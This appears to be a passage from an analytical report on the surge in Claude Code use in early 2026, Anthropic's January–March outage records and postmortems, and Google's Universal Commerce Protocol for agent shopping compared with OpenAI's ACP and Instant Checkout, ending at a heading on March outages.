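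*AI #151* had 24 headings in its table of contents even without its material on Claude Code and Cowork. In the period it covers, Google closed an AI deal with Apple, the US military announced that it would put Grok on its classified networks, and authorities in several countries opened investigations into Grok because it had produced sexualised images of real people. By *AI #153*, Mowshowitz had fallen behind on other subjects because of what he called "Anthropic Vision week". Anthropic was still taking up much of his time, but he had put off the next Claude Code post until the following Tuesday. The fifth post in that series had 35 headings on coding agents alone.

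Other newsletters gave the products less space. The 16 January issue of *The Memo* (lifearchitect, 2026) led with Boston Dynamics' use of Google's Gemini in its robots, Nvidia's Rubin chips, and an item about Claude and a tomato plant. Willison ranked "Coding agents get even more attention" second among his January themes, behind his predictions for the year and just ahead of OpenClaw, an agent from outside Anthropic that had gone "very viral" by the end of the month.

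Large outlets also covered the story. The Wall Street Journal reported that Claude was taking the AI world by storm and that even "non-nerds" were impressed, and the Bloomberg podcast *Odd Lots* devoted an episode to Claude Code. Nolan wrote in Fortune on 24 January that the excitement had few equals since ChatGPT's debut, and described people with no programming background using Claude Code to book theatre tickets and file their taxes. Her article also covered other Anthropic news, opening with the company's fundraising and its chief executive's criticism of the White House at Davos. Claude Code may have received a larger share of attention among investors, since Morgan Stanley described it and Cowork as dominating investors' conversations.

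So Mowshowitz's description fits the news that programmers, investors and other close followers of AI were reading, but "dominated" would be too strong for AI news as a whole. The amount of coverage also doesn't prove that many people were using Claude Code, although each article about filing taxes with it presumably led some readers to try it.

### What the usage figures show

The best evidence of actual use comes from Anthropic's announcement of 12 February. Besides the doubling of revenue, it reported that Claude Code's weekly users had doubled since 1 January. Doubling in six weeks means growth of about 12% a week. If the growth was steady, Claude Code had about a quarter more weekly users on 15 January than at New Year. Growth on this scale could well have overwhelmed a service already running near full load.

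The starting date makes the growth look faster than it was, though. Many programmers were on holiday on 1 January, and some of the increase must have come from people who had used Claude Code in early December and were back at work. These returning users would have loaded the servers as much as new customers did, but Anthropic had presumably coped with most of the returning users before Christmas. A comparison with early December would be more informative, but Anthropic did not give one.

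A count of weekly users also doesn't show how much each person uses the product. Someone who asks one question counts the same as someone who keeps three sessions running all week. Revenue doesn't show this either, since most subscribers pay the same however much they use their agents.

Claude's share of visits to AI chatbots, however, rose only from 1.6% to 2.0% during 2025, while ChatGPT still had 68% and Gemini 18%, according to figures from the analytics firm Similarweb that Mowshowitz reported in *AI #149*. Nolan reports that the number of daily desktop visitors to Claude's website grew by 12% worldwide in the first weeks of 2026, and that Claude's total web audience had more than doubled since December 2024.

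These figures are compatible with the surge in Claude Code because they measure the chatbot audience, and a programmer can run Claude Code in a terminal all day without opening Claude's website. That programmer can send the servers more text in an afternoon than a casual visitor to the site sends in months. Anthropic could therefore have a tiny share of the chatbot audience and still run short of chips.

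### The share of public code

On 5 February 2026 SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies chips and data centres, published *Claude Code is the Inflection Point*. In it, O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos (2026) estimated that Claude Code made 4% of public commits on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code. They forecast that it would make more than 20% of all daily commits by the end of the year.

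SemiAnalysis credits the chart to GitHub data and its own analysts, but does not say beside the figure how it counted the commits. The easiest way to count Claude Code's commits is to search for the line naming Claude as co-author, which the tool adds by default. If SemiAnalysis did this, it missed commits from users who had switched the line off and from those who let Claude write the code but made the commit themselves.

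Any count of public commits also misses private projects, where companies keep most of their code. Cherny named Uber, Netflix and Spotify among Claude Code's customers, and little of their engineers' work with it would show up. The 4% could therefore be too low for software as a whole. It could also be too high, because hobbyists who like trying new tools often work in public, and because a commit can be anything from one corrected word to thousands of lines. Cherny alone made 497 commits in 30 days, so a few people like him can outweigh many ordinary programmers.

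Even an exact count of commits would be only a rough guide to the load on Anthropic's servers. An agent might need three or three hundred model calls to produce a commit, and much of what people do with Claude Code and Cowork, such as sorting receipts, produces no commits.

Going from 4% to 20% in eleven months would mean doubling about every five months. Weekly users had doubled in six weeks, so the forecast wasn't extreme by the standards of that winter. O'Laughlin and colleagues also pointed to a 2025 survey of programmers by the website Stack Overflow, in which 84% used AI but only 31% used coding agents, leaving plenty of room for growth. But they were extending a trend, and their firm sells the economic model of Anthropic that the article promotes.

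SemiAnalysis also forecast that a lack of compute would hold back Anthropic's growth. It reasoned that more compute means more revenue, and expected Anthropic to add as much electrical power for its data centres as OpenAI over three years. Anthropic had signed large contracts for computing power in late 2025, but a contract adds no capacity until the chips are running. If SemiAnalysis was right, Anthropic's revenue and user figures for that winter understate demand, because they include only the customers it had the servers to supply.

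## What failed in January 2026, and why

The outage tracker page *Claude AI* (2026) recorded no incidents in Anthropic's services from 27 December to 6 January. That period includes most of the week in which Anthropic doubled its usage limits. The first incident came on Wednesday 7 January, and by 22 January the tracker had listed 18, four of them based only on users' reports.

The timing fits Mowshowitz's view that demand was straining the servers, since most customers were back at work by then. But software companies also tend to pause changes over Christmas and resume them in January, and a software change caused the longest outage in the table below.

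| Date | Time (UTC) | What went wrong | Products affected | Published cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 January | 09:09–10:04 (55 min) | Errors on Opus 4.5 | claude.ai, Console, API | None |
| 8 January | 17:23–21:57 (4 h 34 min) | Slow responses on Sonnet 4.5 | claude.ai, API, Claude Code | None |
| 10 January | 14:33–15:41 (1 h 8 min) | Errors on Sonnet 4.5 with very long inputs | claude.ai, API, Claude Code | None |
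| 12 January | 18:10–20:14 (2 h 4 min) | Errors on several models, including Opus 4.5 | claude.ai, Console, API, Claude Code | Configuration mismatch (for Opus 4.5) |
| 13 January | 07:27–07:49 (22 min) | Errors on Opus 4.5 | claude.ai, Console, API, Claude Code | The same mismatch |
| 14 January | 08:34–14:17 (5 h 43 min) | Errors on Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | claude.ai, API, Claude Code | A software deployment that reduced capacity |
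| 21 January | about 14:00–15:26 (1 h 26 min) | Errors and slow responses on Sonnet 4.5 | claude.ai, Console, API, Claude Code | Too little compute allocated to meet demand |
| 28 January | 11:30–11:50 and 13:41–14:12 (51 min) | Errors on Opus 4.5 | claude.ai, Console, API, Claude Code | None |

The times in the table come from Anthropic's status page. They show when the errors began or ended if Anthropic reported that, and otherwise when the company opened or closed its record of the incident. The Console is the website where developers manage their use of the API.

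Anthropic published no explanation for the first three incidents. Its *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.5* (2026), the record for 7 January, does not list Claude Code among the affected products. The slow responses of 8 January look more like a shortage of capacity, because a nearly full service slows down before it fails. After 20 minutes, Anthropic reported in *Increased latency on Sonnet 4.5* (2026) that it had identified the problem, but it never said what the problem was. Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Sonnet 4.5 1M context* (2026) concerns a version of the model that accepts up to a million tokens. Inputs that long need a lot of memory, so a shortage is plausible there too, but so is a fault in that version's software.

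### Uneven traffic on 12 and 13 January

In a postmortem attached to *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026), Anthropic attributed the errors of 12 and 13 January to mismatched configurations on its inference servers. The mismatch made the load balancer distribute traffic unevenly, which overloaded some servers. Anthropic corrected the configuration and added safeguards against similar mismatches.

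The company didn't say which setting was wrong. For example, a load balancer could send two servers the same number of calls when one can handle only half as many as the other. The weaker server would then be overloaded while the other still had room.

The postmortem gives a total of about two hours across two incidents, which is hard to match with the records. Anthropic's separate record for Opus 4.5 on 12 January covers 53 minutes, and adding the 22 minutes of the following morning makes an hour and a quarter. Anthropic's *Elevated rate of errors for multiple models* (2026) covers just over two hours on 12 January, and using that figure instead makes the total almost two and a half hours. The postmortem mentions only Opus 4.5, so the other models' errors that evening may have had a different cause.

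Cowork, which Anthropic launched on 12 January, probably wasn't the main cause of the errors. The postmortem doesn't mention it, and the errors returned at 07:27 UTC the next morning, when it was almost midnight in California and about 2:30 a.m. in New York, an unlikely time for a rush of American customers. Cowork may have added some traffic to servers that were already overloaded, but the records don't show how much.

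### The deployment of 14 January

Anthropic did publish a cause for the long outage on the day before Mowshowitz's report. According to the postmortem in *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5* (2026), the cause was "a service deployment that temporarily reduced our serving capacity". A deployment, which puts new or changed software into operation, can reduce capacity by taking too many servers out of use or by making each of them slower. Anthropic didn't say which had happened. The company reversed the deployment and restored full capacity.

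Anthropic posted this explanation at 15:44 UTC on 14 January, less than an hour and a half after closing the incident. *Outage in Claude* (2026), the copy of the incident record on the tracker IsDown, lacks the postmortem, so anyone relying on it would think Anthropic had not explained the six-hour outage.

Anthropic put the outage at about four hours. It began to roll out a fix at 09:34, but the fix apparently didn't last. The company was working on the problem again at 10:16 and didn't have a lasting fix until 13:31. Without the 42 minutes between 09:34 and 10:16, the errors lasted about four and a quarter hours, which may be how Anthropic arrived at its figure.

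The outage lasted from 12:30 to 6:15 a.m. in California, which was most of the working day in Europe, so it disrupted European programmers most. American customers were mostly asleep, so it can't have been caused by them all starting work at once.

### The shortage of 21 January

A week later, Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2026) did attribute errors and slow responses in the API to "insufficient compute capacity allocated to meet demand". Anthropic fixed the problem by assigning more servers to the model, and promised better monitoring to catch such shortages earlier.

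The chips that Anthropic "allocated" must have been ones it already had. It reported that it had identified the problem at 15:01 and had a fix in place by 15:28, and nobody can buy and install new chips in 27 minutes. The chips might have been idle, serving another model, or doing research. The postmortem therefore shows that Sonnet 4.5 had too few servers that afternoon. Whether Anthropic as a whole had too few depends on what those chips had been doing before, which it did not disclose.

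The shortage began at about nine in the morning in New York, which was mid-afternoon in most of Europe. American programmers were starting work while European ones were still busy, so rising demand could easily exceed a fixed allocation. Anthropic opened the public record only at 14:44 UTC, about 45 minutes after the errors began. Its promise of better monitoring suggests it had been slow to see the shortage coming.

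### Was demand overwhelming the servers?

Two of the three explanations were already public when Mowshowitz's newsletter appeared on 15 January, and neither mentioned growth. The only postmortem that supports his explanation came six days later. It covered an incident that affected one model for less than an hour and a half, and it can't show what caused the previous week's failures.

High demand may still have made those failures worse. Suppose a faulty load balancer sends the busiest server 1.5 times the average load. If the average load is 50% of capacity, the busiest server runs at 75%, and users may notice only slower answers. If the average is 80%, the busiest server receives 120% of its capacity, and calls to it fail. The fault overloads a server only when the average load exceeds 1/1.5, or about 67%, of capacity.

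A bad deployment works in a similar way. If it removes a fraction f of the capacity, utilisation rises from ρ to

ρ / (1 − f).

If a service running at 60% of capacity loses a fifth of that capacity, its load rises to 75% of what remains and it keeps working. If it was running at 85%, the load would be 106% of the remaining capacity, so it has to reject requests or let the queue grow.

In both examples, the failure required both the fault and high demand, so an engineer could reasonably call the fault the cause and still want more servers. Anthropic could correct a configuration or reverse a deployment within hours, and doing so restored the service without new chips. More spare capacity would have made both faults less harmful, but it costs far more and takes much longer to add.

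The tracker's entries after the outage are rough evidence that ordinary demand had not already exceeded Anthropic's full capacity. If it had, the service should have failed again on the afternoon of 14 January, when Americans were at work, but the tracker lists no further errors that day. On 15 January it lists only a problem with compaction, the summarising of long conversations. It lists nothing from 16 to 19 January, although Anthropic opened Cowork to Pro subscribers on the 16th.

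Those four days were an easy test because they included a weekend and an American public holiday. Anthropic may also have turned away some requests without recording an incident. Trouble returned on Tuesday 20 January, just after the long weekend, when Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had errors for about an hour, according to IsDown's *Outage in Claude* (2026). The shortage followed on Wednesday.

Mowshowitz was probably right that Anthropic had little capacity to spare. But his sentence is a weaker explanation of that week's outages, because Anthropic had traced the two outages it had explained to its own mistakes. A customer could still understandably have blamed growth, since Anthropic had an incident open for more than 8 of the 44 hours between the evening of 12 January and the afternoon of 14 January.

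### January compared with November and December

January had slightly more incidents than December, but they lasted less time in total. IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report* (2026) lists 24 incidents in January, 5 of them major, lasting about 89 hours combined. Its *LLM Providers Status Report* (2026) lists 20 in December, 7 of them major, lasting about 185 hours combined.

The difference of four incidents could easily be chance, since a gap of six or seven would be normal if failures occurred at random at the same average rate in both months. The totals in hours are even less informative because a few long records dominate them. On 25 January, Anthropic had a fix for errors on Opus 4.5 in under two hours, but its incident record shows it was still monitoring the result the next morning. IsDown counted the incident as more than 30 hours, a third of its January total. About another 29 hours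 came from three faults that did not stop the models from answering: one hid subscribers' usage limits, one charged new customers without giving them access, and the third was the compaction problem. December's total includes a long-running bug that kept some iPhone customers from getting the plans they had paid for.

IsDown's figures for November are incomplete, but its records of individual incidents and Anthropic's own records show at least twelve incidents on nine days, lasting about 18 hours in all. According to IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), the longest affected Sonnet and Haiku, Anthropic's smaller models, for about four hours on 20 November. IsDown also reports that a problem at an outside supplier disrupted claude.ai for about three hours on 18 November, and that Opus 4.5 had errors for about three hours on 25 November, the day after its release.

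Some of December's failures also had nothing to do with demand. On 5 December claude.ai was unavailable for 35 minutes until an outside provider fixed the fault, according to IsDown. On 14 December, a Sunday, several models failed for 78 minutes. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025) attributes the failure to a network routing misconfiguration. In a Hacker News discussion of the same title, started by pablo24602, an Anthropic engineer said that the network had received conflicting directions to some of the model servers, and that requests sent the wrong way were lost. Anthropic took about 75 minutes to find the problem, and spare servers on the unreachable part of the network would not have helped.

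Opus 4.5 then had errors on three consecutive days before Christmas, for a total of about four and a half hours. The longest incident, on 22 December, lasted more than two hours, according to Anthropic's record. The company gave no causes. Opus 4.5 was therefore already unreliable before the new year, but the clear jump in the number of incidents came in February, when IsDown counted 55.

### What an uptime percentage means in hours

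Companies usually state reliability as uptime, the percentage of a period in which a service worked. If u is the uptime as a fraction and H is the number of hours in the period, the service was down for

(1 − u) × H hours.

January has 744 hours. An uptime of 99% therefore allows 7.4 hours of failure in the month, and 99.9% allows about 45 minutes.

The three January postmortems cover about 2 hours, 4 hours and 1 hour 26 minutes, for a total of about 7.4 hours. If Claude had failed completely during those hours and worked perfectly otherwise, its uptime for January would have been 99%. Adding the unexplained incidents in the table, the hour on 20 January, two short incidents on 22 January and the two hours on 25 January brings the total to about 18.5 hours and reduces uptime to 97.5%. IsDown's figure of 89 hours would reduce it to 88%.

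None of these three percentages is Claude's true uptime for January, because most of the incidents affected only one or two models, and for part of the time the models were slow rather than unavailable. Published percentages have the same problem, because whoever calculates them has to decide how to count a partial failure. If half of all requests fail for four hours, that could count as four, two or zero hours of downtime.

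For comparison, Uptime Institute (2026), a data-centre research firm, reports that Anthropic put its API's availability at about 99.05% over the 90 days to late April. That amounts to roughly 20 hours of disruption, which the firm calls substandard for business services.

### What a status page can't show

Anthropic's status page shows when an incident started and ended and which products it affected. It does not show what share of requests failed or how many users had trouble, as BTW Media pointed out in its coverage of a later outage. Anthropic itself decides whether to label an incident "minor" or "major".

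The missing error rate is especially important for agents, which make many calls in a row. If 5% of calls failed at random during an incident, a chatbot user who asked one question would have a 95% chance of getting an answer. An agent that needed 41 calls, the average for a Copilot session, would complete all of them only 12% of the time without retries. Claude Code does retry, so it would usually recover from scattered errors, but it can't recover from a failure that outlasts its retries. Without the error rate, a reader can't tell which kind of failure a user faced.

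Incident records also depend on people deciding to open them. An Anthropic engineer wrote in the Hacker News discussion that opening an incident as soon as users are affected becomes an instinct, and several customers praised the company's prompt notices in December. IsDown found no reported incidents in January for Google's Gemini, xAI or DeepSeek, but warned that a provider with more incidents may only be reporting more openly.

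Users' reports can fill some of the gaps. On 13 January the *Claude AI* tracker detected a possible 39-minute outage that matches none of the official incidents it lists, though it may have been a false alarm. A larger set of reports comes from Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services. Its parent company, Ookla, counted the days on which reports about a service exceeded ten times that service's daily median. Claude had 39 such days in the first quarter of 2026, out of 51 for four major AI apps, according to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. The four apps had six in total a year earlier.

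That is good evidence that Claude's users had a bad quarter, but it doesn't single out January. User growth also inflates the count. If Claude had several times as many users in 2026 as in early 2025, an equally serious failure would produce several times as many complaints and pass the threshold more easily. Users can mistake the cause of a problem, too. During December's routing failure, one claude.ai user got a message that he had used up his quota, and another reported the same.

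No public record shows the load on Anthropic's servers in January or how much of it came from each product. When Anthropic lists Claude Code as affected, that means Claude Code's users had errors, but the traffic that filled the servers may have come from elsewhere. The January records did not list Cowork as a separate product. Anthropic's *All Systems Operational* (2026) shows that Cowork had its own entry by 10 June, but that entry tracks whether Cowork is working, not how much computing power its users consume.

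## Google's Universal Commerce Protocol

The newsletter in which Mowshowitz reported the strain on Anthropic's servers also covered Google's launch of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a published set of rules that lets AI agents buy from online shops. The launch had no causal link to the strain.

Google announced UCP on 11 January 2026. In *New tech and tools for retailers to succeed*, Srinivasan (2026), who runs Google's advertising and commerce business, named Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart as its co-developers. More than 20 other companies endorsed the protocol, including Visa, Mastercard and Stripe.

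Without a common standard, every shopping agent needs its own connection to every shop. Luis Rijo, who covers online marketing, gives the example in *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) of 50 agents and 50 retailers, which would need 2,500 separate connections. With UCP, each retailer describes its shop once and each agent learns to read these descriptions, for a total of 100 tasks. The actual reduction in work is smaller, because an AI company may still want to test and approve each shop, as Google does.

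### How a shop and an agent connect

A shop that supports UCP publishes a profile, which is a file at a fixed address on its website. According to the official specification, *Universal Commerce Protocol* (2026), the profile lists the shop's capabilities, such as checkout, and the payment methods it accepts. The agent also has a profile and sends that profile's address with every request. The shop compares the two profiles, keeps the capabilities that both support, and uses the latest version they share. If they have nothing in common, the shop can send a link to its ordinary website, where the customer can finish the purchase.

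An agent doesn't have to register with a shop before sending it requests. It can sign its requests cryptographically, and the shop can check the signature against a public key in the agent's profile. The signature shows who sent the request but not whether the sender is trustworthy, so the specification recommends that shops also keep a list of agents they have approved.

At launch, agents couldn't search for products through UCP. Panter (2026) noted in *Working Notes* on 15 January that only identity, checkout and ordering were ready. Catalogue search followed in March. By late November, the Universal Commerce Protocol's *Core Concepts* also listed hotel bookings, food orders and questions about a shop's policies.

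A wallet such as Google Pay issues a payment token, a code that stands in for the customer's card and is unrelated to the tokens that language models read. The agent passes this code to the shop, which charges the customer through its usual payment company. The agent isn't supposed to handle the card number. The shop remains the merchant of record, meaning that it is the seller and is financially liable for the sale.

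UCP also works with two of Google's earlier protocols. One of them, Agent2Agent (A2A), lets agents communicate with each other, and a shop with its own agent can exchange UCP messages over A2A. Other shops can use an ordinary web API or the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides proof that the customer agreed to a purchase. By default, the Universal Commerce Protocol's *Checkout Capability* requires customers to complete the checkout themselves on a trusted screen. If the shop and the agent both support AP2, the agent can complete it with "mandates", which are statements of the order's terms and the payment, signed with the customer's private key. Signing happens outside the agent, which makes it harder for the agent to fake the customer's consent. But a mandate doesn't prove that the agent chose well, because instructions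 hidden in a web page could still mislead the agent into offering the customer a bad deal to sign.

### One purchase, from question to order

*Under the Hood*, by Google engineers Handa and Gupta (2026), demonstrates UCP with an imaginary flower shop. The example covers the profile, the checkout and a discount. The specification describes the search and payment steps.

Suppose a customer asks an assistant for red roses. The assistant reads the shop's profile and finds that the shop supports checkout, discount codes and delivery, and accepts Google Pay and Shop Pay. It searches the catalogue, finds a bouquet for $35 and shows it to the customer, who says yes.

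The agent sends the shop the bouquet's identifier and a quantity of one. The shop opens a checkout session and returns its ID and a total of 3500, which means $35.00 because UCP expresses dollar prices in whole cents. When the agent adds the discount code 10OFF, the shop subtracts 350 and returns a total of 3150, or $31.50. If the shop still needs something, such as a delivery address, it marks the checkout as incomplete until the agent supplies it.

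The customer then checks the order and approves the payment with Google Pay. The agent sends the resulting payment token to the shop, which charges the customer, marks the checkout as completed and creates the order. The shop can then send the agent delivery updates.

The process can stop partway if the customer's bank wants to verify the payment. The shop then returns a link, and the customer has to complete the bank's check before the agent tries again. UCP also lets each shop decide how much agents can do alone. A shop can, for example, insist that the customer personally review an expensive order or a first purchase.

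### The "exclusive" discount

Mowshowitz noted that retailers could offer shoppers an exclusive discount through UCP, but warned that they could raise the list price first. A shop that normally sells a rug for $200 could list it at $250 and offer 20% off, so the customer would still pay $200.

Google's announcement presents these exclusive offers as part of Direct Offers, a separate advertising pilot, although UCP can also handle discount codes. The warning applies to both. In the flower-shop example, the shop reports the current price, the discount and the total, but not what the bouquet cost last week. An agent could protect its user by ignoring the discount and comparing final prices across shops. Mowshowitz described a possible trick and gave no example of a shop that had used it.

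### The rival protocol and the prediction

OpenAI and Stripe published their Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) on 29 September 2025, together with Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT. ACP originally covered much less than UCP. The investment firm Activant Capital describes it as a deliberately narrow standard for managing a checkout and passing payment tokens within a chat. The narrow scope made ACP easier to adopt, and a shop that already used Stripe could sometimes do so with a single change to its settings.

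Mowshowitz took his comparison of UCP and ACP from the technology analyst Ben Thompson. In Thompson's account, OpenAI and Stripe built ACP specifically for ChatGPT, while UCP is meant for any company's agents and is more capable and flexible, but also more complex. Mowshowitz concluded that if UCP was well designed, it should win outside ChatGPT, "pitting OpenAI's walled garden against everyone else combined".

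The contrast between ACP and UCP was slightly overstated. Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT in a radical shift* (2025) reports that other AI platforms and payment processors could use ACP too. Stripe, which co-wrote ACP, also endorsed UCP at launch, so companies didn't have to choose between them. But there was still a strong argument that other AI companies had reason to avoid a standard their largest competitor had built for its own product.

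### OpenAI's retreat from Instant Checkout

OpenAI's rival product, Instant Checkout, failed within six months. Walmart had offered about 200,000 products through it since November 2025. *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026) reports that shoppers were roughly three times less likely to complete a purchase inside ChatGPT than if they clicked through to Walmart's website. Some of that gap may exist because people who click through are probably keener to buy. Walmart ended the trial and chose to put its assistant, Sparky, into ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, with customers paying in Walmart's own system.

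OpenAI removed Instant Checkout on 4 March 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. Several people involved told Modern Retail (2026) that the feature hadn't driven sales. OpenAI said the first version "did not offer the level of flexibility" the company wanted, as quoted in TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery*.

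OpenAI kept ACP but changed its purpose. In *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 24 March, it presented the protocol as the basis for browsing and comparing products. Shops could now use ACP to supply their catalogues. They could also build apps inside ChatGPT, though most appeared to send customers to the shop's own site to pay, according to Forrester's *Agentic Payments In B2C Commerce*.

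In November OpenAI tried again to let agents pay. Its *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a wallet that keeps card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase. OpenAI built it with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, and offered it first to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. Shops can accept these payments with their existing systems unless their websites block agents or their fraud checks reject them. If the wallet works as OpenAI describes, a shop may be able to sell to ChatGPT's agents without adopting either protocol.

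### How far UCP had spread by December 2026

The Universal Commerce Protocol (2026) project announced on 24 April that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe had joined its Tech Council, the group that steers the standard. Amazon's decision was the most surprising. Modern Retail's *Amazon joins Google-backed shopping effort, suggesting a shift in AI strategy* (2026) describes Amazon as "noticeably absent" from Google's partners in January, and Rijo notes that Amazon had blocked several AI companies' crawlers, including Google's, eight months before joining. A seat on the council gives Amazon a say in the standard, but it doesn't mean that other companies' agents can buy from Amazon's store.

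Actual checkouts spread more slowly. Rijo dates the first ones, at Target and Walmart, to the day of the announcement. That date is doubtful, because Srinivasan wrote the same day that the checkout feature was coming "soon". In May, Google extended checkout from AI Mode, its conversational search, to standard search results. It also announced an expansion to hotels and food delivery, and to Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom.

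Much of that expansion was unfinished in the autumn. *Google Plans To Adopt UCP Draft Spec For AI Mode Hotel Booking* (Southern, 2026) reports that the hotel-booking rules were still a draft in late September and that Google planned to adopt them "over the coming months". In October Google was gradually giving selected US shops access to a new page for managing UCP in Merchant Center, its service for retailers. Shops in Canada and Australia would have to wait until 2027, according to Rijo (2026) in *Canada and Australia face 2027 wait for Google's Merchant Center UCP hub*.

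Selected shops can let customers pay on Google, send them to the shop's own website with their carts already filled, or let them sign in with their store accounts. The second option resembles what Walmart chose after its trial with OpenAI. Any shop can publish a profile under the UCP standard, but Google decides which shops get a checkout button in its products.

It is unclear how many shops use UCP. Google's pages don't give the number it has admitted. A caption in Rijo's September article puts adoption at "just 26 sites", but the figure is weak evidence without an explanation of how they were counted. Salesforce has made adoption easier for shops that use its software. These shops can turn on UCP and publish a profile from their settings, according to Salesforce's *Configuration and Discovery*.

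One Japanese payment company was still at the testing stage. FinWave Japan's *SBペイメントサービス、UCP活用の「AIコマースシミュレータ」を開発* (2026) describes a simulator that SB Payment Service announced on 29 October to help shops find out what they would have to change. The simulator moved no real money, and its chat function gave scripted replies to keywords instead of using a language model.

There is little sales evidence. *Getting Your Product Into ChatGPT Isn't The Hard Part* (Jarboe, 2026) reports that orders from AI shopping had grown fifteenfold on Shopify. That figure isn't specific to UCP, and if orders started from a very small base, the total could still be small. There seems to be no public figure for Google's checkout comparable to Walmart's. Jarboe also describes tests by the software-testing firm QAwerk, which found that shops' checkouts, product data and refunds were not ready for agents.

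Evidence on security is weaker still, because it comes mostly from UCP's design. Payment tokens limit what a thief could learn from a compromised agent, and signatures make impersonation harder, but the design doesn't show how often fraud or mistaken orders occur in practice. The service is also open only to selected shops, so it has not yet been tested against the full range of dishonest ones.

### Whether the prediction has held

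Mowshowitz's prediction has held up fairly well on which standard companies would support. Outside ChatGPT, UCP has the broadest backing, and its supporters include Microsoft, Meta and one of ACP's two creators. But "everyone else combined" was an exaggeration. Forrester notes that Alipay, the Chinese payment company, launched its own payment protocol and supports shopping in Alibaba's Qwen app, which reportedly had 300 million monthly users.

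It is too early to call UCP the winner in actual shopping. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) argues that no single protocol is likely to win and that merchants shouldn't wait for one. In March, after Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, Forrester suggested that the two companies might together beat Google, but Amazon joined UCP's council in April.

Walmart, which had helped develop UCP, preferred to bring customers back to its own checkout, and Google now offers shops a way to do the same. The prediction did not account for this either, because it assumed that the competition would be between two ways of buying through an AI company's product. A common standard still helps an agent that only fills the cart, but the AI company then has much less control over the sale than either Google or OpenAI first proposed.

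## Tighter limits, outages and quality complaints, February to April 2026

IsDown counted 55 Claude incidents in February 2026, up from 24 in January. Several failures on Anthropic's strongest models lasted for hours.

### The February outages

On the morning of 3 February, New York time, every Claude model returned errors. IsDown's *Elevated error rate on API across all Claude models* (2026) gives their duration as 13 minutes, but Anthropic had identified the problem by 15:46 UTC and did not close the incident until 16:07. According to IsDown, the errors returned two hours later for four minutes and affected a smaller share of requests. Opus 4.5 then had errors for two and a half hours. Anthropic opened its public incident record almost an hour after the Opus errors began, according to its *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.5* (2026).

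More outages followed on 17 and 25 February, affecting newer models. Most of the times below come from Anthropic's own records, such as *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) for the first outage on 17 February and *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6* (2026) for the first on 25 February.

| Date | Time (UTC) | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | 15:46–16:07 (21 min) | Errors on all models |
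| 3 February | 17:52–17:56 (4 min) | Errors on all models, on fewer requests |
| 3 February | 20:08–22:38 (2 h 30 min) | Errors on Opus 4.5 |
| 17 February | 13:13–16:39 (3 h 26 min) | Errors on Opus 4.6 |
| 17 February | 19:20–21:05 (1 h 45 min) | Errors on Opus 4.6 in the API and Claude Code |
| 25 February | 13:58–16:22 (2 h 24 min) | Errors on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| 25 February | 17:15–17:50 (35 min) | Errors on several models in the API |
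| 25 February | 19:15–19:37 (22 min) | Errors on Opus 4.6 |

Anthropic gave no cause for the outages of 17 and 25 February, but their timing fits a shortage of capacity. The two long ones began between 8 and 9 a.m. in New York, when Americans were starting work and Europeans were still working. The Sonnet 4.5 shortage of 21 January had begun at about the same hour. 17 February was also the Tuesday after an American public holiday, and in January Claude had failed on the first working day after a long weekend.

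Other evidence suggests causes besides overload. IsDown's *Anthropic Outage History* (2026) lists five incidents on 23 and 24 February, four of which began before 8 a.m. in New York. Users reported widespread 500 errors on 3 February, and IsDown noted the same code in the 35-minute incident of 25 February. That code points to an internal fault, not an overload. One of the longest problems that week was a bug in Claude's desktop app, unrelated to the servers. It stopped the app from opening for some users on 25 February, and Anthropic took seven and a half hours to release a corrected version.

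### The new users of late February

On Monday 2 March, claude.ai and Claude's apps went down for about four hours. This time Anthropic did mention demand, thanking users for their patience "while experiencing unprecedented demand for Claude over the last week" in a statement quoted by Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication.

Much of that week's demand came from a political dispute. Anthropic did not allow customers to use its models for surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the US Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the department's classified network. Some people online urged others to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, and Claude's app spent several days at the top of Apple's App Store. Anthropic reported that free users had grown by more than 60% since January and paid subscribers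 had more than doubled since October. The dispute can explain only part of that growth, since both periods include the winter surge in Claude Code.

People who downloaded a chat app because of a news story put a very different load on the servers from programmers running agents. Even on the lowest estimate, Couch's daily use of Claude Code took as much electricity as hundreds of ordinary chatbot queries. If a new user asks ten questions a day, it would take dozens of new users to consume as much electricity as Couch did. But each new user also has to create an account and log in, and logging in adds work for systems that don't run the model.

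The outage of 2 March seems to have started with logins. Half an hour after opening the incident record *Elevated errors on claude.ai, console, and claude code* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the API was working and that the problem was in claude.ai and in the paths for logging in and out. A surge of new users could plausibly have overloaded those paths while the chips running the models still had spare capacity, but Anthropic never confirmed this. In its statement, the company mentioned both the demand and the outage without saying that one caused the other, and its incident record gives no cause.

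At 13:37 UTC Anthropic discovered that some API methods were failing too, so Carrier Management was not entirely right to report that businesses using the models in their own systems had no trouble.

### More outages in March

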